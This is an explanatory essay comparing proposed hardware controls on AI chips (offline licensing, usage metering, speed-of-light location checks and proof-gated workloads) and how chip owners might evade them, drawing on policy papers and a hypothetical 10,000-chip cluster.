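# Proof-gated workloads compared with offline licensing, usage metering and location checks on AI chips

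## What an AI chip can be made to check before it runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for the large matrix calculations on which modern AI depends. The biggest AI models need thousands of these chips working together, and only a handful of companies can design or manufacture them. Governments that want a say in who builds powerful AI have therefore focused on the chips. The United States restricted their export to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later, but smugglers have evaded them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to get past inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

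Export rules apply mainly at the point of sale. Researchers and some lawmakers have proposed controls that stay with the chip afterwards. The maker would build or update the chip so that it refuses work, or reports to an authority, depending on a condition such as a valid license, a permitted location or a limit on the amount of computation. More demanding controls would inspect the computation itself, and under the most demanding, a chip would run a program only after checking a mathematical proof of what that program can do. Controls that inspect more of the computation tend to be harder to build and more intrusive for the owner, so a regulator has reason to ask how little inspection its goal requires.

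### Chips, workloads and a cluster of 10,000

Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once; Nvidia is the leading designer. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a narrower design, built mainly for matrix operations. A workload is the program, model and data that someone gives a chip, or a cluster of connected chips, to run. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, separates AI work into training and inference. In training, a model learns from large datasets. In inference, a trained model is applied to new data, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. The same GPUs can do either, which is a large part of why they are hard to govern.

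Computing work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an International AI Safety Report estimate cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Suppose a company owns a cluster of 10,000 AI chips and tells a regulator that the cluster serves a chatbot. That size is realistic, since Erich Grunewald, who studies the governance of computing power, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggled shipments range from a few GPUs to 10,000 at a time. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia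 H100 chips, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days. If the company's chips matched DeepSeek's and the work divided evenly among them, the cluster could repeat DeepSeek's training run in under two weeks. The company's claim may be true, but the regulator's problem is that a cluster that can serve a chatbot can also train a model like V3.

### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

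A regulator outside the data center depends on messages from the chips, and the owner, who has physical possession of the chips, may want to falsify those messages. Digital signatures are the basic defense. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves it, and uses that key to compute a signature on each message. Anyone with the matching public key, including the verifier, can check that the message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot use the public key to produce a new signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a measuring chip that generates its own pair of keys, shares the public key before any measurement starts, and signs every measurement with the private key.

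If an owner can replace the code that requests a chip's signature, the chip will sign false readings with a genuine key. That code is firmware, the low-level software that manages a device's basic functions. Under secure boot, a chip runs only firmware that carries its maker's signature. Many devices also have rollback protection, which rejects firmware older than a version number stored in secure memory, so that an owner cannot reinstall an early release with a known flaw.

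Some component has to check the first signature, and nothing checks that component. Engineers call this component the root of trust. The *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". On a chip, it is usually a small piece of hardware and fixed code, and an attacker who breaks it can forge everything that depends on it.

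Attestation extends the same idea to an outside party. In NIST's definition, a device digitally signs a set of measurements stored securely in its hardware, and the party that requested them validates both the signature and the measurements. A measurement is typically a short fingerprint of the loaded software, which changes if the software does. A regulator who receives the fingerprint can establish that a particular program is on the chip, but somebody must have examined that program beforehand to determine whether it is acceptable.

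Much of this technology is already in use. iPhones use it to block unauthorized applications, and Google uses it to check remotely that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs verify their firmware and protect against rollback, though CNAS doubts that these features would withstand an attacker with physical access. However, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that current hardware has neither the kind of licensing described below nor location checks based on reply times, and that neither can be added to chips that lack certain firmware.

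### Four questions about the cluster

The proposed controls differ in the question they put to a chip and in the signal from which they take the answer.

| Question | Control | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| May this chip run? | Offline licensing | A signed license, which the chip checks locally |
| Where is it? | Location check | The time that a signed reply takes to reach a server |
| How much has it done? | Usage metering | A counter that the owner cannot falsify |
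| What is it computing? | Attested or monitored workload | A trustworthy record of the workload |
| What is it computing? | Proof-gated workload | A program together with a formal proof about it |

In the licensing scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, a regulator issues each chip a cryptographic license that expires after a set amount of computation, and the owner must then get another. If all 10,000 chips in the cluster hold valid licenses, the regulator knows that the issuer approved those chips for that period or amount of computation. A smuggled chip would presumably fail to get a renewal. The license adds no information about the chatbot beyond what the issuer had when signing it, so if the issuer relied on the owner's claims, those claims remain unchecked.

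A location check measures how quickly a chip replies to a server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. For the cluster, this could confirm, for example, that the chips are in Malaysia and have not moved on to China. It would not identify the people using them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese firms rent computing power from data centers abroad instead of buying chips, and a chip rented this way stays at its documented location.

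Usage metering measures the total computation that chips perform. Suppose each of the company's chips can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the peak of an H100 at the precision common in training, and sustains 40 percent of that. The 10,000 counters would record about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day in total and take about 290 days to reach 10^26. If they recorded only 10^25 FLOP over a year, the owner cannot have used the cluster for a 10^26 FLOP training run, whatever software it ran. A high total would not prove that such a run took place, because a busy chatbot also uses a lot of computation. The regulator also needs to know that the counters cover every chip in the cluster and that the cluster did not pool its work with chips elsewhere.

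Meter readings taken over time reveal a little more about the kind of work a chip is doing. O'Gara and colleagues list steady operation near peak throughput and certain patterns of communication between chips as signs of large-scale training. Demand for a chatbot would normally rise and fall with its users. They also point out that an owner could disguise the pattern by adding irrelevant computation. Metering used this way overlaps with the fourth question, because the regulator is trying to infer the kind of work from these patterns.

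Only content-level evidence, meaning trustworthy information about what a workload computes, bears directly on the owner's claim. This evidence could be signed logs of the software, model and data that the cluster loaded. An auditor might use them to establish that the chips ran inference on a finished model whose weights, the learned numbers inside it, stayed the same all month. Training changes the weights, so this would be strong evidence against secret training on the chips that the logs cover.

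A proof is checked earlier and covers a narrower point. In proof-carrying code, the supplier sends a program with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys a published policy, and a chip could check such a proof before starting a workload. The policy for our cluster might be that the program never modifies the model's weights. No one can prove in this way that a program "serves a chatbot", because that also depends on facts about customers and purposes. Someone has to choose a formal property to stand in for it, and the proof covers only that property. A program proven to leave the weights unchanged could still answer questions about building weapons.

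### Verification and enforcement

Each of these signals can be used both to verify whether an owner kept a rule and to enforce the rule by stopping the chip from breaking it. For example, a location check is used for verification when it sends the chip's approximate position to a regulator, and it becomes part of enforcement when the chip shuts down because the check places it in a forbidden country.

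Two American legislative proposals illustrate verification and enforcement. The Chip Security Act, a verification measure, would require a means of knowing where advanced chips are. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the bill accepts site inspections and sworn company statements as well as signals from the chips, and it gives nobody the power to disable a chip found in the wrong place. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans a stricter proposal for next year that would add enforcement by requiring every advanced chip to check a license before connecting. Neither proposal is law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act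 to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

Nvidia has begun to expand chip tracking on its own initiative. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some cloud providers abroad will have to run the company's Fleet Intelligence software, which confirms the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Some location tracking is therefore in commercial use, while designs that enforce restrictions on chips remain proposals. One of the more drastic is *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which would scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each would independently check for a current authorization and stop the chip from working without one.

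Verification often has consequences, even though it can look like the weaker option. A government that learns of a diverted shipment can prosecute the seller or cut off further exports. A regulator can also renew licenses only for owners who supply satisfactory evidence, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for existing chips. Enforcement would then be delayed, because an owner who broke the rules the day after a renewal could carry on until the license ran out.

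Verification cannot bind an owner who no longer cares about the findings. Security researchers call anyone who tries to defeat a control an adversary, even an ordinary company dodging a regulation. They distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who cheat openly. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a covert adversary. Dozens of its employees helped modify cars so that they incorrectly passed emissions tests, and the scheme made sense only as long as the testers did not notice. Their example of an overt adversary is a state that openly abandons a treaty and assigns thousands of experts to work on disabling the controls in its chips.

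Covert and overt adversaries call for different hardware. A control against a covert adversary needs to make cheating visible, so it may be enough for tampering to leave traces an inspector would find. If the adversary is overt, the chip has to stop working before the attacker gets around the control. Petrie and Aarne's design, flexHEG, is an add-on that would check updatable rules on the chip itself. When the purpose is to guarantee future behavior, they therefore want it to include an enclosure that can permanently disable the chip under attack.

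A covert owner of the 10,000 chips would probably cheat only in part. It might train a model on some of the chips while the rest serve chatbot users, tamper with a few and report those as lost, and let few employees know. Good records and occasional inspections have a reasonable chance of catching this, and the risk of being caught may be enough to deter it. An overt owner would stop sending location replies and meter readings. The regulator would know at once that something was wrong, but the training would continue unless the chips blocked it.

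## Offline licensing: whether a chip may run

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid permission, and the authority that grants permissions stops the chip by declining to grant the next one. No shutdown signal is needed. An owner who has stopped cooperating could ignore an order to shut down, and could block a signal by disconnecting the chips from the network. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calls this design a deadman's switch, like the control that stops a train when the driver lets go of it. The paper uses it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

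### One license cycle

When a chip in the company's cluster of 10,000 powers on, its usage allowance, meaning the work it may do before it needs permission again, is zero. The chip generates and outputs a long random number, called a nonce, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a license for that nonce with its private key, and the owner loads the license onto the chip. The chip checks the signature against its stored copy of the authority's public key and confirms that the license is for the nonce it just generated. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a specified amount to its allowance and begins work. The allowance falls as the chip computes, and when it reaches zero the chip stops, or in some designs slows down sharply, until the owner loads another license.

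The nonce ties the license to one chip, because every other chip has generated a different number. It also prevents reuse. If the owner saves this week's license and loads it again next week, the signature is still genuine, but the license no longer matches the chip's new nonce. Editing the number in the file would invalidate the signature. The old license would work only if the chip generated the same nonce again, and a 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that if authorities had already issued 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new nonce matching any of them would be about 1 in 10^25. Attackers could target the random number generator, since a chip made to repeat nonces would accept old licenses. The paper proposes combining several sources of randomness to guard against this.

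"Offline" means that the chip needs no connection between license renewals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips periodically "check in" for an extension, and the license may arrive over a network or on physical media. If a data center has no internet connection for security reasons, a technician could carry the nonces out on a drive and bring the licenses back. The authority never needs a live connection to the building, which owners would probably find easier to accept than remote monitoring.

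The drawback is that nobody can recall a license once the chip has accepted it. An authority that refuses all further licenses still has to wait for the current ones to run out, so a larger allowance means a longer delay. With a week of allowance left, the company's cluster could do another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2 percent of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Smaller runs are harder to stop, and an owner with a month's allowance could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run twice before a refusal took effect.

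### A firmware version for existing chips

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest form of licensing that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. His license is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a license number, and a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's circuits). His example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

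This basic version has no nonce, so the regulator can sign licenses in advance. The chip takes the next one from its own memory when it boots or when the previous allowance runs out. Before accepting the license, the chip checks that it names this chip, that its number is higher than any already used, that the allowance is sensible (not negative, for example), and that the signature is genuine. It then records the number, raises its allowance and starts counting down.

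A chip that relies on its own record of past licenses needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Signing the record would not be enough, because an owner could copy the memory, use a license, and then restore the copy, erasing the record of that license. Petrie prefers to use spare eFuses, tiny links on the chip that can be burned once and never restored. Chips already use eFuses for rollback protection, and he guesses that perhaps tens or hundreds of bits are free. If each license uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years needs licenses that last at least 18 days each. A shortage of secure memory therefore pushes the regulator toward longer licenses, which make it slower to shut a chip off. For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie falls back on the nonce method, in which the chip generates a fresh request each time it boots and waits for a signed reply.

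The wording of the rule changed as the design developed. Petrie's introduction, describing earlier proposals, still refers to chips that need an "up-to-date" license, while the summary of the revised paper requires an "unused" one. "Unused" is more accurate because an isolated chip can check whether it has already used a license. It cannot easily check whether a date has passed, since its owner could tamper with any clock it relies on.

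Petrie rates two security features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection, and either the tamper-resistant memory or the nonce variant. Without the first, an owner could load firmware that does not check licenses. He gives medium importance to three more: attestation that the chip has the new firmware and is using its licenses, duplicate meters that can expose tampering when their readings disagree, and packaging that reveals or resists physical attack. He infers from a product brief for Nvidia's H100 that the chip already has both of the highly important features, though he could not determine how much secure memory remains free.

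On that basis he estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year, with a rough proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He made these estimates as an outsider, and he says that unpublished details of the chips' architecture could change them. They also depend on a chip maker deciding to do the work. Such licensing still did not exist two years later, perhaps more because chip makers lacked commercial or legal pressure to build it than because the engineering estimate was wrong. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a similar sequence, starting with firmware licenses on chips exported to countries where diversion is likely and moving to hardened hardware after 18 months to four years of work by leading firms.

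The main weakness of a firmware lock is that one flaw may unlock every chip. Security researcher Rohlf (2024) likens such schemes to digital rights management, the technology that tries to stop people copying films and games they have bought. If all chips share a memory bug that lets an attacker run arbitrary code, bypassing the lock on a second chip takes almost no extra effort. The defender needs each chip to require separate work, for instance because the attacker must extract a different key from each one with custom equipment. Patching helps less than usual because the people who hold the chips would rather keep the bug. CNAS proposes a security module that stops a chip from operating if its firmware is outdated, which would force owners to install the patch, but only if they have not already used the flaw to disable the module.

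### A slowdown instead of a stop

RAND, an American research organization, published its own version in a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that under RAND's scheme, a GPU whose license has expired drops to 1 percent of its computing performance instead of switching off. The company's 10,000 chips would then have the computing power of 100. A 10^26 FLOP run that needed 290 days at full speed would take about 80 years, and the V3 run would take a little over three years. This slowdown would prevent large-scale training nearly as well as a halt, though the owner could still run some inference.

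RAND also observed that the H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data transfers, and that a designer could add logic to cap those counts at a level set by the license. Ansari considers this the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined attacker. The counters exist for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them.

Ansari notes that RAND compared offline licensing with Intel On Demand, a program that sold the use of circuits already present in a server processor. According to Intel, customers could pay once to activate a feature on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors or pay according to use. RAND regarded the product as commercially viable, but Intel has since apparently abandoned it. TechSpot reports that the program's public code was archived on November 10, 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip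 licensing initiative* adds that Intel removed most of the documentation from its website. Customers had complained of paying again for silicon they already owned. An earlier Intel scheme, which sold codes to unlock extra cache memory and Hyper-Threading, met the same hostility, and TechRadar says Intel quickly discontinued it.

NVIDIA still sells virtual GPU software that is closer to RAND's design. The software divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines, each of which needs a license. NVIDIA's *Licensing* states that a machine with no license runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to an idle level until it obtains one. A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server also loses performance once its grace period ends. A machine without a network connection can read its license from a file on its own disk, much as in Petrie's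 design.

Customers therefore already run data centers on expiring licenses, and issuing and renewing them is routine. The commercial examples offer much less evidence about security, because Nvidia enforces its license in software, against customers who mostly intend to pay. A government licensing scheme would have to withstand people who can physically tamper with the hardware and have a strong reason to defeat it. Intel's experience also suggests that buyers will resist the lock unless the law requires it or, as Petrie proposes, accepting it allows sales that export rules would otherwise prohibit.

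### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, written the following year, addresses the weakness of a single lock by using thousands of security blocks on each chip. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licenses, keeps its own allowance and controls a small but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. A block without an allowance stops performing its operation, and the chip's results become faulty.

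An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic beside them, then repeat the job on the next chip, whereas in most computer security finding one way in is enough. Engineers can edit a finished circuit with a focused beam of ions, but the most common tools for this are too coarse for the features of the latest chips, and making thousands of edits per chip would be very slow. A designer could still leave a route through the chip that no block controls, so the paper calls for an audit of the layout to check for one.

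All this takes up surprisingly little of the chip. The largest part of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, for which designers have published compact versions with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that comes to 36,000, and the paper rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

and an H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would account for 400 million / 80 billion = 0.5 percent. The paper treats this as the share of the chip's area as well, which assumes that the blocks pack about as densely as the rest of the chip. The harder part is probably placement. Each block has to sit in the path of some working circuit without delaying it, and the paper concedes that thousands of them could complicate the physical design.

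Communication may also be a bigger burden than the silicon. The paper estimates that exporting the nonces requires about 10 kilobytes of output per chip. That looks low for the full design, because 10,000 blocks with 128-bit nonces produce 160 kilobytes, or 1.6 gigabytes for the company's cluster at each renewal. The paper acknowledges that isolated data centers may worry about leaks. Because the nonces are random, an inspector could not distinguish them from encrypted data being smuggled out. The authority would also need to produce 20 billion signatures a day for a million such chips renewed twice daily.

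Putting several kinds of block on one chip would guard against a flaw common to all blocks of one type. The paper includes one kind that uses no cryptography. The maker burns 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the authority a copy. At each renewal the block picks 50 of them at random and unlocks only if the license contains the right values. An owner could record every answer, but 100 licenses over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, half of the secret. On a typical request the owner would still have to guess about 25 bits, with a chance of about one in 34 million (2^25). If the block takes a second per attempt, success would take about a year.

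Nobody appears to have built a chip with these blocks. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari adds that even after a design is ready, new hardware takes years to manufacture and longer to displace the chips already in use.

### What a license can depend on

A chip can check only a few of the conditions a government might attach to a license. It can check that the license contains its own identity number or nonce, which ties the license to that chip, and it can count its work, which makes the allowance a simple meter. Time is harder to check, for the reason already given. Petrie uses clock cycles because they track running time more closely than a count of operations does. In the embedded design, the allowance falls only when the chip performs an operation, so a chip left idle with the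 power on stays licensed indefinitely.

The remaining conditions depend on what the authority knows when it signs. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes offline licensing as a way to enforce restrictions on particular users or places. A license cannot detect who has the chip or where it is, so the authority has to learn this from an application, an inspection or a separate location check before granting or refusing the license. Petrie's application form could include fields for the owner, the location and the intended use. A smuggler would have to lie on the form, and if a surprise inspection found chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licenses for those particular chips. For similar cases, O'Gara and colleagues recommend offline licensing for chips exported to countries where theft or re-export is a serious risk.

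The chip never receives the company's answer about intended use. Suppose the company writes "chatbot" on the form and receives 10^15 cycles for each of its chips. Each cycle lowers the allowance by one, whether the chip is answering a customer or training a secret model. The license check doesn't examine the program, so the same valid license covers both harmless and dangerous workloads. A regulator who discovers that the actual use differs from the stated one can only refuse the next license.

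Offline licensing is feasible partly because the chip does not need to identify its workload. Petrie compares it with Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognize mining and slow it down without slowing games. He expects licensing to be simpler to build because it does not have to tell workloads apart. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that later versions could issue licenses for particular model weights or approved workloads, but the chip would then need a reliable way to identify what it was running.

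### Stolen keys, outages and chips already sold

Anyone who copies the authority's private key can sign unlimited licenses, and every chip that trusts the key will accept them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key without revealing it, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft exposes only one batch. Both of Petrie's papers also suggest requiring several parties to sign, so that one stolen key is not enough to issue a license. In the firmware design, the maker's firmware-signing key needs equal protection, because a thief or corrupt employee could use it to sign a version that ignores licenses.

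Recovering from the theft of the authority's private key would be difficult in either design. Petrie's firmware contains the matching public key, so the maker could replace it in an update, but an owner with a supply of forged licenses would have no reason to install the update. The embedded design hardwires the public key into the circuit, which protects it from tampering but also makes it impossible to replace. Blocks with the matching public key would accept forged licenses for the rest of the chip's life, and the chip would stay locked only if enough of its other blocks used different keys.

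Losing a key could be as damaging as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would use up their last licenses and never run again. The proposed defense is to store encrypted backups in several places, but each place then needs guarding.

An accident or cyberattack that takes the licensing authority offline could idle thousands of chips whose operators have done nothing wrong. The embedded design addresses this by making each license last for days, which gives engineers time to restore the connection or to send nonces and licenses by satellite link or courier. This helps only while the chips stay on. The allowance returns to zero at every restart, and licenses saved earlier would not match the new nonces, so a power cut during an outage would stop the whole cluster. Petrie's firmware design is more resilient because a restarted chip loses the rest of its current license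 but can load another from memory.

The same reserve helps a dishonest owner, who could stockpile licenses and keep running a chip long after the regulator had decided to stop issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attested proof that the chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. The regulator still has to decide how many unused licenses to allow, and each extra week of protection against outages also lets an owner keep running the chip for another week after a refusal.

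Foreign buyers may worry more about being deliberately refused a license than about an accidental outage. Ansari argues that the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because many states will not accept chips that another government can turn off. Dividing the authority to disable chips among several countries might help, but Ansari finds no detailed design for doing so.

The most immediate gap is chips already in use, because an embedded off-switch cannot be added to a finished chip. Owners can still install new firmware, and Petrie lists ways to encourage this. Governments could require the update by law, or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, could make it a condition of favorable treatment for future purchases. Chipmakers could also make the warranty depend on it. The owner would then use attestation to show that the new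 firmware is installed and that the chip can no longer return to the old version.

Rohlf argues that unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has the lock, an adversary will get its computing power from those that do not. In 2024, he pointed to China's plans to start at least 18 semiconductor projects that year. His claim that there would be "no protection at all" is overstated, because a buyer forced onto older or less efficient chips pays more for the same computation. His objection is stronger for chips that smugglers have already delivered. The owners of those chips have no legal purchases to protect and probably no valid warranty, and the chips will keep working with their existing firmware.

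## Location checks: where a chip is

A licensing authority that wants to keep chips out of a particular country needs to find out where they are. It can take the owner's word or send an inspector. A location check instead gets evidence from the chip itself, and it has to work even when the owner has smuggled the chip and wants to hide that.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises against relying on satellite positioning, although it is accurate to about 3 meters in good conditions. A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals. Civilian signals are unencrypted, and militaries keep the encrypted ones for their own use, so a chip's owner can broadcast false signals to the receiver. One research team broadcast false signals with equipment that cost about $200, and another used them to steer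 an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. Receivers also need a clear view of the sky, which a chip in a metal rack inside a data center lacks. Internet addresses are no more reliable, because the owner can route the chip's traffic through a computer in another country.

### Timing a signed reply

IAPS prefers to locate a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message. Suppose the company says its 10,000 chips are near Kuala Lumpur, and the regulator has a server in Singapore, about 300 km away. The server sends one of the chips a nonce (a fresh random number, as in licensing) and starts a timer. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends back the signature. When the reply arrives, the server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key.

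The owner cannot prepare a reply in advance, because the owner doesn't know the nonce until the server sends it. A computer closer to the server cannot answer for the chip, as long as the private key has never left the chip. The server does all the timing, so tampering with the chip's clock doesn't change the measured response time.

The message travels to the chip and back in the round-trip time t. If c is the speed of light, the distance d between the server and the chip can be at most

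d = c · t / 2

Light covers about 300,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km from Singapore. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland.

Light travels more slowly in optical fiber, at about 200,000 km per second. If the regulator assumes the signal went by fiber, the same 10 ms round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km. IAPS writes the formula for a one-way trip, at 200 km per millisecond, so 5 ms each way also gives 1,000 km.

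The time the chip spends signing also counts toward t, and each extra millisecond raises the maximum distance by 150 km at light speed. The regulator could safely subtract an allowance for signing only if it knew the chip could not sign faster. Otherwise, an owner could speed up the signing and make the chip appear closer than it is.

Additional servers narrow the area. If a second server, in Bangkok, gets its reply in 15 ms, the chip must be within 2,250 km of Bangkok as well as within 1,500 km of Singapore. That rules out Surabaya, Indonesia, for instance, which is close enough to Singapore but too far from Bangkok. Ruling out a forbidden country is usually easier, because one quick reply to a well-placed server is enough.

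### Delay adds distance and cannot remove it

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply or sending it by a roundabout route, but can't make it look nearer than it is, because the reply would have to travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 ms to reply even over a perfectly straight link, and could not meet a 10 ms limit. Delay therefore doesn't help a smuggler, as long as the regulator treats a slow reply as failing to show that the chip is in a permitted place.

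This guarantee holds only if the regulator calculates distance using the speed of light in a vacuum. Radio and laser links carry signals at almost that speed, so an owner could use one to get around a limit based on the slower speed of signals in fiber. A chip 1,500 km away that replied in 10 ms would then appear to be within 1,000 km. IAPS expects this attack to take a lot of effort, and suspects that converting the signal between fiber and radio or laser might use up the time saved.

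Many chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the stricter limit. After experiments with real reply times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. A long delay is poor evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one of the report's examples, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times farther from Seoul.

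Some researchers use typical internet delays to estimate a chip's most likely position. With enough well-placed servers, the median error can fall below 10 km. But these estimates are easier to manipulate than a maximum distance. IAPS cites an experiment in which attackers added delays and moved a device's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the servers shifted the location by about 700 km.

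An owner could also lease dark fiber, a private line that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Replies would arrive sooner than the estimate assumes, so the chip would seem closer than it is. IAPS puts the cost of such a line between Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, and Gdansk in Poland at $7,800 to $117,000 a month. The simple maximum would still hold, because light travels through dark fiber at the same speed of about 200,000 km per second.

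Locations near a border are hard to verify with either method. Kaliningrad and Gdansk are about 100 km apart, so a signal at light speed would take about 0.67 ms to travel between them and back. A server in Gdansk would need a reply within that time to rule out Kaliningrad, and only a chip in or very near Gdansk could reply that quickly.

### Two chips and a server in Osaka

IAPS illustrates the method with measured delays between Japanese and Chinese data centers. In the first case, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest server is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 ms each way, which at fiber speed puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. IAPS concludes that the chip is not plausibly in China. Part of North Korea is within that range, but IAPS doubts that a signal from such a poorly connected country could reach Osaka in under 5 ms.

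In the second case, the company resells the chip to a restricted buyer in Shanghai. The signal now takes 24.24 ms each way and the maximum distance rises to 4,848 km, so the regulator cannot rule out China and has a reason to investigate. Most of this delay comes from the route, as Shanghai is only about 1,400 km from Osaka. If the buyer leased a direct fiber line, the maximum would fall toward 1,400 km, but the circle would still include Shanghai.

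The stricter limit can also lead to inquiries into honest owners. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip's maximum distance from the server would be about 1,400 km, far enough to reach part of northeastern China. A server in Tokyo would probably fix this, so the number of servers needed depends mostly on how many permitted data centers are close to restricted countries. IAPS thinks a few servers would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, while parts of Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city or subregion.

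IAPS expected the system to need several dozen servers at most, and to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It based the cost on very tentative figures of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At the top of those ranges, 50 servers would cost $1 million in about two and a half years.

A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer reports, is much higher, at 100 to 500 new servers near major data centers costing roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The regulator might reduce this cost by renting servers, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud service. Even the highest figure is small compared with the value of the trade that location checks would help police. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested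 a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China, with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

The chips may also need only modest changes. Each chip needs software that responds to the servers and a unique secret key in protected storage. IAPS believes the security modules already in Nvidia and AMD chips could probably do this after a firmware update. The H100 demonstration supports that view, but the chips' owners were willing participants, so it didn't test whether a smuggler could defeat the system.

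El Español, drawing on an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares the proposed system to Apple's Find My, which shows owners where their phones and headphones are. The comparison slightly overstates the system's precision, because a timed reply gives only a chip's maximum distance from a server. As the comparison suggests, the chip's maker or an authority could request its location long after the sale.

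### Copied keys and silent chips

If someone with physical access to a chip extracts its private key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can answer the server while the chip is used in China. The signatures would be valid and the replies quick, so the regulator would see nothing wrong. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 keys, which might be too much trouble if each extraction takes skilled work, but would be much easier if one firmware flaw exposed every key.

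In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose to identify a chip by its physical characteristics, which are harder for an attacker to copy than a key stored in memory. Their prototype recognized GPUs it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. A working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, and with an error rate of 0.1 percent it would still misidentify ten chips in the company's cluster. It would also have to take the fingerprint quickly or tie it securely to the timed reply. If taking the fingerprint added 10 ms to the exchange, the maximum distance would grow by 1,500 km.

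A smuggler might leave the chips unable to answer instead of forging their answers. Silence is ambiguous because honest owners' chips may also be switched off, broken, in storage or on an isolated network. IAPS would treat silence as suspicious and use it to decide where to send investigators, which could work well for large diversions. With daily location checks, the 2,400 chips in the smuggling case that CNAS described would all have gone silent or started to answer too slowly within a day or so of leaving Malaysia. The regulator could also refuse to issue silent chips their next license.

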